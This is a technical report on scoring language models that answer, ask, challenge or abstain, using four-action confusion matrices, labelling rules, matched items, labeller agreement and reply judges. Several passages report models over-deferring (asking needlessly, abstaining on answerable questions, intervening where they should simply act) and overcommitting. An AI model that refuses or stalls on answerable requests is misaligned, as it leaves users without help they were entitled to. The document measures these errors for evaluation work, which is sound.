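# Action Confusion Matrices for Models That Answer, Ask, Challenge or Abstain, and What a Single Score Hides

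## The four actions and the table that compares them

An action confusion matrix is a table that shows, for each item in a test, which kind of reply was appropriate and which kind the language model gave. Most tests of language models check whether an answer is right. But some requests have no right answer as written, because the user has left out a detail, believes something false, or wants to know something that nobody has recorded. The model then has to withhold the answer, and there is more than one way to do that.

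Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as their running example of ambiguity. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, so the question has two correct answers and the user presumably wants one of them. Small changes to it produce requests that call for four different actions. (The last two requests in the table are invented.)

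| Action | What the model does | A request that calls for it | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Gives the content requested, taking the request as it stands | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* film? | Names Sterling Holloway |
| Ask | Requests a missing detail that would change the right answer | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Inquires which film the user means |
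| Challenge | Says that something the request assumes is false | Why did Disney cast Scarlett Johansson as the snake in the 1967 film? | Points out that Johansson was not in that film |
| Abstain | Says that it cannot give a supported answer, and no question to the user would fix that | How many times did Holloway clear his throat while recording the part? | Admits that it knows of no record of this |

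Whether an item calls for Ask or Abstain depends on whether the user can supply the missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who wants to know how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner can supply, so the item calls for Ask. A model that replied "I don't know" would avoid guessing a dose, but it would leave the owner without an answer it could have given after one short question.

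Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, counts any reply that does not answer directly as abstention, whether the model asks about the weight, points out a false premise or admits ignorance. This suits their purpose of testing whether models hold back when they should, but it cannot show when a model chooses the wrong one of these three responses.

Challenges can be hard to spot in real replies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with prompts in which a student or a professor cites a false statement and asks for reading material on it. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, but often softened the wording, for example by calling the statement "an oversimplification" when it needed a plain correction, and 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with affirmation. A reply can also answer and ask at once, and the judging instructions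 in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) allow for that. An evaluator who wants one action per reply needs a rule for replies that combine actions.

No published benchmark appears to score exactly these four actions. Tang and colleagues score three: answer, clarify and abstain. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) is close in method, because it edits each of eight base requests into four versions, but it has a request for support where the set used here has Challenge. For one base request, the model sees a table of gross and net revenue for three quarters. If the user asks for second-quarter net revenue, the model should answer. If the word "net" is missing, it should ask which figure the user means. If the user wants a spreadsheet cell changed and the model has no access to the spreadsheet, it should request access. If the user wants fourth-quarter revenue, which the table lacks,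 and the rules forbid any other source, it should abstain.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also uses four actions, for models that can call an external tool such as a weather service: answer directly, call the tool, ask a follow-up question, or admit inability. Its findings apply to the four actions in this report only to the extent that the two sets match.

### What a cell means

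An item's gold action is the action it calls for under the test's labelling rule. In machine learning, a "gold" label is one that the evaluator treats as correct, though people can dispute the rule behind it. The predicted action is what the model did, as judged from its reply by a person or an automatic judge. The term "predicted" comes from classification, where a program predicts a label.

The action matrix is a table of counts with gold actions as rows and predicted actions as columns. Each test item adds 1 to a single cell. The table below shows the name of each outcome in place of its count.

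| Gold action (row) / predicted action (column) | Answer | Ask | Challenge | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right action | over-deferral | over-deferral | over-deferral |
| Ask | overcommitment | right action | wrong deferral | wrong deferral |
| Challenge | overcommitment | wrong deferral | right action | wrong deferral |
| Abstain | overcommitment | wrong deferral | wrong deferral | right action |

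Suppose the user doesn't say which film they mean. The item then belongs in the Ask row. If the model asks which film, the item falls on the diagonal, where the gold and predicted actions agree. If the model replies only "Scarlett Johansson", the item falls in the Answer column. This error is overcommitment, which means answering when the gold action is Ask, Challenge or Abstain. If the model says it can't know who voiced the snake, the item falls in the Abstain column. This error is a wrong deferral, because the model was right not to answer but chose the wrong alternative. Over-deferral is asking, challenging or abstaining when the gold action is Answer, for instance asking which film the user means when the user has already named it.

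The top-left cell counts requests that called for an answer and got one. The answer may still be wrong, for example because the model named the wrong actor, so correctness is measured separately.

Unlu writes the overcommitment rate as a conditional probability, with $a^*$ for the gold action and $\hat a$ for the predicted one:

$$P(\hat a = \text{Answer} \mid a^* \neq \text{Answer})$$

The opposite error rate, $P(\hat a \neq \text{Answer} \mid a^* = \text{Answer})$, is Unlu's "undercommitment" and the over-deferral rate here. Neither rate counts wrong deferrals, which increased in Unlu's test when a change of prompt eliminated overcommitment. Of the 24 items that did not call for an answer, a model with an ordinary prompt answered 10, deferred in the right way on 11 and deferred in the wrong way on 3 (the counts follow from Unlu's percentages). Under another prompt, which listed the possible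 actions and required a confidence rating from 0 to 100, the model answered none of the 24, but it deferred in the right way on only 14 and in the wrong way on 10. The test was tiny, with one model and the gold labels visible in the same session, so these figures illustrate the distinction but don't show how models behave in general.

Recall and precision describe one action at a time. Write $n_{ij}$ for the number of items with gold action $i$ and predicted action $j$. Then

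$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{precision}_j = \frac{n_{jj}}{\sum_i n_{ij}}$$

Recall is the share of a row that lies on the diagonal, or how often the model took an action when that action was correct. Precision is the share of a column that lies on the diagonal, or how often an action was correct when the model took it. The two can differ widely. In When2Call, the correct action for 1,295 questions was to admit inability, because no available tool could answer them. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, chose that admission for 50 of them, a recall of 3.9%, and chose a tool call for 1,030. It chose the admission only 55 times in the whole test, so its precision was 91%.

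Published matrices differ in layout, so readers need to check what the rows and columns represent. IEEE's *Confusion matrices*, an undated reference page, puts actual classes in rows and predicted classes in columns. So do Ross and colleagues and *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of whether models use, ignore, update or ask about stored information. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, put the model's behaviour in rows and the type of question in columns. Both layouts are legitimate, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will swap recall and precision. For example, Llama 3.1 70B admits inability in 4% of the cases where it should, but a reader who made this mistake would think it did so in 91% of them.

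### Two senses of calibration

In work on language models, "calibration" mostly refers to stated probabilities. A model has good confidence calibration if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right. Action miscalibration is a systematic tendency to take an action more or less often than the cases call for. An evaluator can see it in the matrix even if the model never states a probability.

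A system can have either fault without the other. A model that answers every request, and so never asks a question, could still give probabilities that match the observed frequencies perfectly. On the snake question, for example, it might answer Johansson with a probability of 50%, and half of the users who send that question do mean the 2016 film. Another model could ask, challenge and abstain exactly where the items call for it, yet be badly calibrated because it gives every answer a probability of 99% and only 80% of its answers are right.

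*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) offers evidence that the two things are separate in real models too. Wagner tested how well a score built from a model's confidence in its answer could sort questions into groups, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.64 to 0.84 for sorting right answers from wrong ones, 0.54 to 0.67 for sorting answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and 0.50 to 0.58 on real Reddit questions with false premises.

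These results suggest that, at least in small models, confidence in an answer contains little information about whether the question should have been answered. They do not show that well-calibrated models act badly, because AUROC measures how well confidence ranks cases, not whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in when they abstain, which an accuracy score doesn't show. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 53.8% and 57.8% of 2,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In a second phase, when the models could abstain, Gemma 3 abstained on 68.1% of the questions and Gemma 4 on 15.3%. Gemma 3 abstained on 62.2% of the questions it had answered correctly in the first phase, while Gemma 4 abstained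 on only 16.9% of the questions it had answered incorrectly.

Larger comparisons have found both too little abstention and too much. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) reports that most decision models, which choose from a list of options, rarely choose the option that means no answer. Several recognised 6–27% of customer requests that matched none of the listed purposes, against 85% for the general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-Flash. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled many statements "unknown" that could be logically shown to be true or false.

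### From listening tests to language models

Confusion matrices began in studies of human perception, where experimenters tabulated which sounds or words listeners mistook for others. In *On the prediction of confusion matrices from similarity judgments*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1979) had three observers identify eight complex sounds from visual representations. The observers' similarity judgments predicted well which sounds they would confuse. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, was among the early researchers who brought the table into machine learning, to compare how people and machines classified the same patterns.

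Madhusudhan and colleagues built an early two-way matrix for language models, which compares whether a question is answerable with whether the model answers or abstains. Their test has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with an "I don't know / none of the above" option, and half are unanswerable because the correct option is missing. With a standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo got 48.0% of the answerable questions on Carnatic music right and abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable ones. With a prompt that strongly urged it to abstain when unsure, these figures were 38.4% and 62.2%, so some of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers.

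A two-way table can show that trade, but it can't show when a model abstained but should have asked. The paper's definition of a false positive also includes both wrong answers to answerable questions and any answer to an unanswerable one, so low precision under that definition could come from poor knowledge or from overcommitment.

With four actions, the table has sixteen cells. Once the test fixes how many items call for each action, the row totals are set and twelve of the counts can still vary, but a single score reduces them to one number. Accuracy, for example, is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of items, so it doesn't show which errors the model made. A model that guesses at ambiguous requests can therefore have the same accuracy as one that asks needless questions. Ross and colleagues published their full matrices to show that models with similar accuracy, or similar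 F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), could still err in different ways.

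## Deciding which action each test item calls for

Before an evaluator can fill in the matrix, each test item needs a gold action. A labeller can find it by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first "yes".

1. Does the request assume something false that the answer depends on? Then the gold action is Challenge.
2. Does the request lack a detail that the user could supply and that would change the right answer? Then the gold action is Ask.
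3. Is a supported answer available? Then the gold action is Answer.

An item that gets three noes calls for Abstain.

Harmless slips don't count under the first question. A user who asks who voiced the snake in Disney's 1968 *Jungle Book* has the year wrong but clearly means the 1967 film, so the model can answer and correct the date. But if the user asks why Disney cast Scarlett Johansson in the 1967 film, there is no answer, because she wasn't in it.

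The second question needs more care, because requests nearly always leave something out. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a precise test. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and the model doesn't know one of its preferences. If the same apartment comes out best either way, the model has no reason to ask. In general, let $\Gamma(v)$ be the set of replies that would be right if the missing detail had the value $v$. If every value allows some right reply, the model needs to ask only when

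$$\bigcap_v \Gamma(v) = \varnothing,$$

which means that no single reply is right for every value. If no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting time, learning more about its preferences won't help. Li and colleagues then require the model to propose the cheapest permitted change to the limits. Under the procedure above, such a request calls for Challenge, because it assumes that a suitable apartment exists.

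Under this test, the snake question calls for Ask only if the labelling rule requires a single answer. Otherwise, the model can name Sterling Holloway for 1967 and Johansson for 2016, which is right for both kinds of user, without asking. An evaluator who accepts replies that cover every case should reserve the Ask row for requests that a list can't satisfy, such as when the model has to book one particular flight.

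Labellers can also see ambiguity where there is none. AmbigQA is a widely used collection of search questions that annotators split into more specific readings. Tang and colleagues checked it and found that some questions have only one right answer as worded. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", the annotators had added a reading about the first woman to do so, though the question doesn't mention women. They had also split "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into two readings, though it is one request with two parts. Tang and colleagues kept "Is red bell pepper a fruit or vegetable?" as ambiguous because botanists and cooks classify it differently. A labeller can check any item the same way by asking whether each alternative answers the question as written or a narrower one.

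### Items with two faults

A request can have both a false premise and a missing detail, or it can lack a detail but have no answer even with that detail. In many of these cases only one fault matters, as in the first three invented requests below.

| Request | Faults | Gold action |
|---|---|---|
| When did the actor who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* win an Oscar for the part? | The film is missing, and neither actor won one | Challenge, because naming the film would change nothing |
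| How many times did the actor who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* clear their throat while recording? | The film is missing, and no record exists for either | Abstain, for the same reason |
| How many times did Johansson clear her throat while recording the 1967 film? | The premise is false, and no record exists | Challenge, because "I don't know" would leave the false belief in place |
| My dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. All adult Labradors weigh the same, so how much should I give mine? | The premise is false, and the weight is missing | Challenge or Ask |

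A good reply to the last request would correct the belief and ask for the dog's weight, but the matrix allows only one gold action per item. An evaluator can treat such items in three ways.

One option is a priority order like the one in the procedure above, which puts the Labrador item in the Challenge row. Each item then has one row, so recall and precision can be calculated as usual, but a model that sensibly asks for the weight gets a wrong deferral. Suppose that 20 of 100 items in the Challenge row also lack a detail, and that a model asks on those 20 and challenges the other 80. Its recall for Challenge is 80%. If the labeller had checked for missing details first, those 20 items would be in the Ask row, and the same replies would give a recall of 100% for Challenge.

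The evaluator can also accept more than one action for an item, such as Ask and Challenge. This is fairer to the model, but the item no longer belongs to a single row of the matrix. If the evaluator counts it in the row for whichever action the model took, the row totals depend on the model, and two models' recall figures no longer cover the same items. A model that picks one of the four actions at random would also get the item right half the time instead of a quarter.

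The evaluator can also exclude such items. Li and colleagues vary one source of uncertainty at a time because their rules do not rank sources that occur together. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, likewise puts exactly one fault in each faulty item. With these items excluded, each remaining item fits clearly in one row of the matrix, but the test provides no evidence about requests with two faults.

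Most tests should probably keep items with more than one acceptable action out of the matrix and score them in a separate list, each against its set of acceptable actions. Ranking the actions by priority makes sense if the evaluator has a reason for the order, as in a medical service where an uncorrected false belief does more harm than a delayed question.

### Whose knowledge fixes the label

The third question in the procedure is whether an answer is available, but it doesn't specify to whom. A fact may be in every encyclopedia and still be unknown to a small model. Tang and colleagues argue that the label should depend on the model. They write $\mathcal{W}(x)$ for the set of answers that are correct on some reading of a question $x$, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ for the members of that set that a given model can produce. The size of $\mathcal{M}(x)$ determines the gold action:

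$$|\mathcal{M}(x)| = 0 \Rightarrow \text{Abstain}, \qquad |\mathcal{M}(x)| = 1 \Rightarrow \text{Answer}, \qquad |\mathcal{M}(x)| \geq 2 \Rightarrow \text{Ask}$$

For the snake question, $\mathcal{W}(x)$ always contains Holloway and Johansson. The gold action can still differ between models:

| Answers the model can produce | Gold action from $\mathcal{W}(x)$ | Gold action from $\mathcal{M}(x)$ |
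|---|---|---|
| Holloway and Johansson | Ask | Ask |
| Johansson only | Ask | Answer |
| Neither | Ask | Abstain |

To test whether a model can produce a particular answer, Tang and colleagues ask it a version of the question that singles out that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?", and collect ten replies. The answer counts as producible if at least nine replies give it, so a single reply can change the label. If a model names Johansson in all ten replies about the 2016 film and Holloway in eight about the 1967 film, the label is Answer. One more reply naming Holloway would change it to Ask.

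The argument for model-dependent labels is that a model can't usefully ask which film the user means if it knows of only one. In Tang and colleagues' tests, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance against the model-dependent labels, although earlier work had found that they do well when the labels depend only on the question.

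One objection to basing the correct action on what a model knows is that a model that knows less faces a different test. Suppose two models both reply "Scarlett Johansson". The one that knows both films has overcommitted, while the one that knows only the 2016 film has taken the right action, so it scores better because it knows less. Users who meant the 1967 film get the wrong name from both models. The row totals also differ between the models, which makes their recall hard to compare.

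Another difficulty, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that $\mathcal{M}(x)$ leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A model may recognise that there are two films but be unable to identify who voiced the snake in the first. The rule labels this item Answer, but asking would be better, because the model could then name Johansson for users who mean the 2016 film and abstain for the rest.

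An evaluator can meet much of the objection by reporting both labellings. Labels based on $\mathcal{W}(x)$ give every model the same rows, so they suit comparisons between models and show how well users are served. Labels based on $\mathcal{M}(x)$ show whether a model acts sensibly given what it knows. Suppose a model answers 40 Ask items outright, and the $\mathcal{M}(x)$ labels move 30 of them to the Answer row. Those 30 errors come from not knowing the alternatives, so more training on when to ask wouldn't fix them. The other ten are poor choices of action. Similarly, if a model says "I don't know" to a question with a well-documented answer, this is over-deferral under the $\mathcal{W}(x)$ labels but may be the right action under the $\mathcal{M}(x)$ labels.

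### When asking helps

The label Ask implies that a question to the user would do some good. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, list four conditions under which it ideally would:

- A direct answer would have been wrong.
- The question is relevant and the user can answer it.
- The model could not give the correct answer without the user's reply.
- The model knows the answer to the clarified question.

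They tested six models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. Five were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each ambiguous question, they picked one reading at random as the user's intended meaning. Direct answers were right for 24.7% to 59.1% of all questions, depending on the model. When a direct answer was right, the first condition failed and there was nothing to gain from asking.

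To test the fourth condition, Baan and colleagues replaced each ambiguous question with its clarified version, as if the user had already supplied the missing detail. Accuracy across all questions rose from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The unambiguous questions stayed the same, so the gain on the ambiguous ones alone was larger, roughly 1 point for Qwen3-8B and 16 for Gemini. With the detail supplied, the models still got 31% to 75% of all questions wrong. For most models, lack of knowledge was a bigger obstacle than ambiguity.

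Baan and colleagues examined the second and third conditions only by reading examples. In these runs, each model saw ten of its own sampled answers before choosing whether to answer, ask or abstain. Its questions were generally useful when the samples mentioned their context, such as the US in one and Canada in another. But sometimes the samples differed only because the model was guessing, and it then invented an ambiguity to explain the differences. In one case, it accounted for a second actor in the same role with a film adaptation that doesn't exist, so a user couldn't answer a question about it.

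With labels based on $\mathcal{W}(x)$, the Ask row contains items where a given model would gain nothing from asking. An evaluator can find them by giving the model the clarified question, which is also how Tang and colleagues determine what a model can produce. It seems sensible to keep these items in the row but mark them, so that low recall for Ask doesn't lead a developer to train a model to ask questions whose answers it can't use.

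### Matched items

If all the Ask items in a test are short and all the Answer items are long, a model could choose the right action by length alone. Matched items guard against shortcuts like this. To make them, the labeller edits a request slightly so that its gold action changes, then includes both versions in the test, as Unlu did.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, one version is a task that the model can and should carry out, and the other contains one fault in the instruction, data or tools that should make it stop. In one pair, the user wants the ticket from the boarding-pass email for booking STN-48291. The faulty version leaves out the booking number, and the inbox contains several emails that would fit. In another pair, the user wants a nonstop flight, and the faulty version changes the search limit from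 "at most 0 stops" to "at least 1 stop". Elsewhere, the instruction stays the same but a required tool is missing.

GPT-5.4 wrote the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. A program then ran the intact version of each task to confirm that it was possible. The instructions average 308 characters in the intact versions and 310 in the faulty ones, so length is almost no help in telling them apart.

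Liu and colleagues also listed cases that resemble each type of fault but don't count as one. For example, a user who tells the model to ignore the usual policy has expressed an unusual wish, not a contradiction. A broken tool is a reason to stop only if no other tool can do its job. Any labelling guide would benefit from such a list.

The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly. A model that always acts gets every faulty version wrong, so it scores zero on pairs, although ordinary accuracy could be as high as 50%. A model that always refuses also scores zero. Now take a model that ignores the content and acts with probability $p$ on every item. If its choices are independent, it gets both versions right with probability

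$$p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{4},$$

with the maximum at $p = \tfrac12$. The same reasoning extends to four versions of a request, one for each action. A model that guesses blindly gets all four right with probability at most $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a mean of 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the intact versions correctly but only 59.1% of the faulty ones, so they acted too often.

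Models with similar paired scores could still behave differently. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the intact versions and 65.4% of the faulty ones, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on the intact and faulty versions alongside the paired score. Like AbstentionBench, the benchmark doesn't distinguish asking from refusing.

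Li and colleagues also used matched pairs, but found errors mostly in the opposite direction. On 4,320 scheduling, allocation and similar tasks, GPT-6 Astra chose the right type of response 92.6% of the time and was right on both members of 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. Together, the two studies show that matched items can expose errors in either direction. They differ in models, tasks and scoring, so they don't show that newer models have moved from acting too often to intervening too often.

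Wording unrelated to the gold action can also affect the result. For another 540 pairs, Li and colleagues matched superficial features such as the number of options, and gave each task with and without explicit instructions on what the response had to contain. Those instructions raised Astra's score on pairs from 76.7% to 98.3%. Evaluators should therefore use the same response instructions for every version of an item and for every model.

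### Agreement between labellers and the size of each row

If two people who follow the same rule often disagree about an item's gold action, the matrix partly measures their disagreement. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by computing their labels with exact solvers, but this works only for tasks that a program can solve completely. Other tests need at least two people to label a sample independently.

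Raw agreement can mislead, because two labellers who both mark nearly everything Answer will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

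People seem to agree fairly easily on whether a request is ambiguous, except in hard cases. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and reached a kappa of 0.875. All four disagreements were among the 20 queries that the dataset classed as clear but hard, so a sample of only easy queries would have missed them.

False premises may be harder to label. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), labellers sorted 100 real user questions by whether their premises were true or false, and agreed on 85% of them. The first labeller had already discarded questions they couldn't classify, for example because they lacked the expertise, so agreement on unfiltered questions would probably be lower.

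Labellers can agree much less when the labels are finer. *Why2Speak* (2026) had two people sort 120 interventions into types such as factual correction, concept definition and supplying data. Their kappa was only 0.23, even after items that either person had marked "none" were removed. The paper points out that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies. It also reports which types the two people mixed up, and a test of four actions should do the same. For instance, a table with one labeller's choices in rows and the other's in columns would show whether they confuse Ask with Challenge.

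Kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same label. Liu and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 100 pairs was well designed. All three agreed on 89 pairs, yet kappa was 0.045. The labellers had approved 96% of pairs on average, so the observed agreement between two labellers, about 92.7%, was barely above the 92.3% or so expected by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore preferred Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance and came to 0.921. The simplest safeguard is to report raw agreement and the labellers' own table along with any coefficient.

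Each row also needs enough items. For a recall near 50%, the 95% margin of error with $n$ independent items is about $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 18 percentage points for 30 items, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. Liu and colleagues have 30 to 39 pairs for each type of fault. On the 30 pairs with ambiguous instructions, GLM-5 scored 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.3%. This 20-point gap amounts to only six pairs and could be due to chance.

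If a model abstains on 5% of the items where it should ask, a row of 30 items has a 21% chance of showing no errors in that cell. The evaluator needs 59 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. About 100 items per row is therefore a reasonable minimum for describing one model, and comparing models that differ by a few points takes several hundred. Versions of the same request provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items, because a model that misunderstands the request may fail on every version.

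A random sample of real requests may leave some rows nearly empty. If 3% of requests had a false premise, for example, 1,000 requests would yield only about 30 Challenge items. The evaluator can collect or write more, but the test's mix of cases then differs from the mix in real use. Adding items also doesn't settle disputed labels. If labellers disagree on 15% of a row, a five-point difference between two models may depend on whose labels the evaluator used.

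## Deciding which action a reply took

The gold action determines an item's row in the matrix. To find the column, the evaluator has to decide which action the reply took. Evaluators commonly use one of three methods, which measure different things.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The model picks an action from a list | How the model classifies the request when a prompt tells it to |
| A program searches the reply for phrases such as "I don't know" | The wording of the reply |
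| A person or another model reads the reply and labels it | What a reader who follows written instructions takes the reply to do |

The matrix should show how the model would respond to users, so the evaluator needs the model's ordinary replies rather than its choices from a list of actions.

### Naming an action and taking it

Su and Cardie measured the difference in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, all since superseded. In one run, the models answered the questions, and GPT-5 nano recorded whether each reply answered, asked a clarifying question or refused. In another run, the prompt defined ambiguity and told the models to label each question ambiguous or unambiguous. The table shows five of the ten models.

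| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

GPT-4.1 labelled three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two of the 575. In a matrix based on its labels, recall for Ask would be about 75%, and about half of the clear questions would count as over-deferral. In a matrix based on its replies, both figures are close to zero.

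The models' recognition of ambiguity was weaker than the first column suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates for ambiguous and clear questions differ by only 7 percentage points. Some of the apparent recognition may therefore be a tendency to find ambiguity whenever a prompt mentions it. The low rates of asking don't prove that the models always committed to one reading, because GPT-5 nano had no separate category for replies that named both Holloway and Johansson. Such replies would have counted as ordinary answers.

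Models can also seem to register a problem internally and still answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied maths and code requests with no valid result, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They could distinguish these requests from answerable ones using a model's internal state before it began its reply, with a mean AUROC of 0.939 across eleven models. Yet the models often answered anyway. Evidence that a model has registered a problem, whether from its internal state or its own label, therefore doesn't establish which action its reply took.

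A list of options can also change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the models chose the same extra option only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time.

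Abstention rates varied greatly between the two types of question, but the layout doesn't seem to be the reason, because rewriting the true/false problems with options A, B and C changed the rate only slightly. The multiple-choice questions also covered different material, including science and medicine, and had four substantive options instead of two. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

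The models also chose the extra option about as often when Ling and colleagues changed its label from "Unknown" to a random word, such as "Cerulean". One model's explanation was that the word served as a placeholder for uncertainty. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model interprets an option according to its label.

The extra option led to needless abstentions, but much of the models' uncertainty was probably genuine. Ling and colleagues argue that many of these abstentions were unnecessary, because the models got about 66% of the same problems right once the option was removed. However, guessing between true and false would get 50% right. If the models either solved a problem or guessed at even odds, a score of 66% means they solved only about 32% of the problems.

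Evaluators should therefore use the product's own prompt, and list the four actions only if that prompt does. In Unlu's small test, a prompt that listed the actions eliminated overcommitment. That result may hold for a product that uses the same prompt, but it is little evidence about one that doesn't.

### Phrases and judges

The simplest way to classify ordinary replies is to search them for set phrases. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, used such a search as the first stage of detecting abstentions on AbstentionBench. They prompted models to put the final answer in a box, and a program checked the box for phrases such as "cannot be determined", "unclear" and "false premise". GPT-4.1 mini then judged the replies that had no match.

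A phrase search takes little compute and always gives the same result, but the same phrase can appear in replies that take different actions. "Unknown" is an abstention in most replies but the right answer to "Who wrote *Beowulf*?" A reply that ends "Would you like to hear more about the film?" contains a question but doesn't ask for a missing detail. "False premise" signals a challenge, though a test with only two categories can count it as an abstention.

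*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how often classifying replies by their phrasing produces errors. The researchers gave five open models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A later check found 468 replies with clarifying or refusing language, but only 247 of them did nothing except ask or refuse. A program that treated every match as a deferral would have misclassified the other 221. The search was still useful for choosing which replies to read.

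A judge can consider the whole reply, but its labels depend on its instructions. The prompt that Li, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini counts clarifying questions and corrected premises as abstention, as AbstentionBench does. If a question is ambiguous, a reply that answers every reading can also count as abstention. Even a judge that follows these instructions perfectly can't fill in a matrix with four actions.

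The prompt also gives the judge the gold label, with a warning that it may be wrong. The label may still influence how the judge classifies unclear replies, which would move them toward the diagonal. For example, the judge might classify "It depends on the film" as a question if the gold action is Ask and as an answer if it is Answer. Evaluators should hide the gold action from the judge, and from human readers where possible.

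A judge's labels can also contradict one another. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 nano judge whether each reply answered, asked or refused, and also whether it "only answered", meaning it answered without asking or refusing. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge marked 99.5% of replies as answered, 0.3% as asked and none as refused. At least 99.2% should therefore have been marked "only answered", but the judge gave that label to only 91.7%, so at least 43 of the 575 replies had inconsistent labels. The judge should record only the basic features of a reply, and a program should derive any label that follows from them.

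### Replies that combine actions

The judge can record separately whether a reply answers, asks, challenges or abstains, and which readings of the request it answers, if any. Written rules then turn these features into one predicted action. The table shows a workable set of rules, with invented replies as examples.

| What the reply does | Predicted action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names Johansson, then asks which film the user means | Answer | The user already has a definite answer, possibly for the wrong film |
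| Says that it assumes the 2016 film, then names Johansson | Answer | It still commits to one reading |
| Names Holloway for 1967 and Johansson for 2016 | Answer | The user can read off the answer for either film |
| Tells the dog owner to multiply 5 mg by the dog's weight in kilograms | Ask | It guesses nothing, and the user still has to supply the weight |
| Says that Johansson wasn't in the 1967 film, then names the actor who voiced the snake | Challenge | It answers a corrected question, not the one the user asked |
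| Says that Johansson wasn't in the 1967 film, then explains why Disney cast her in it | Answer | It goes on to accept the false premise |
| Says that it can't tell who is meant, then asks which film | Ask | The user's reply would settle the matter |
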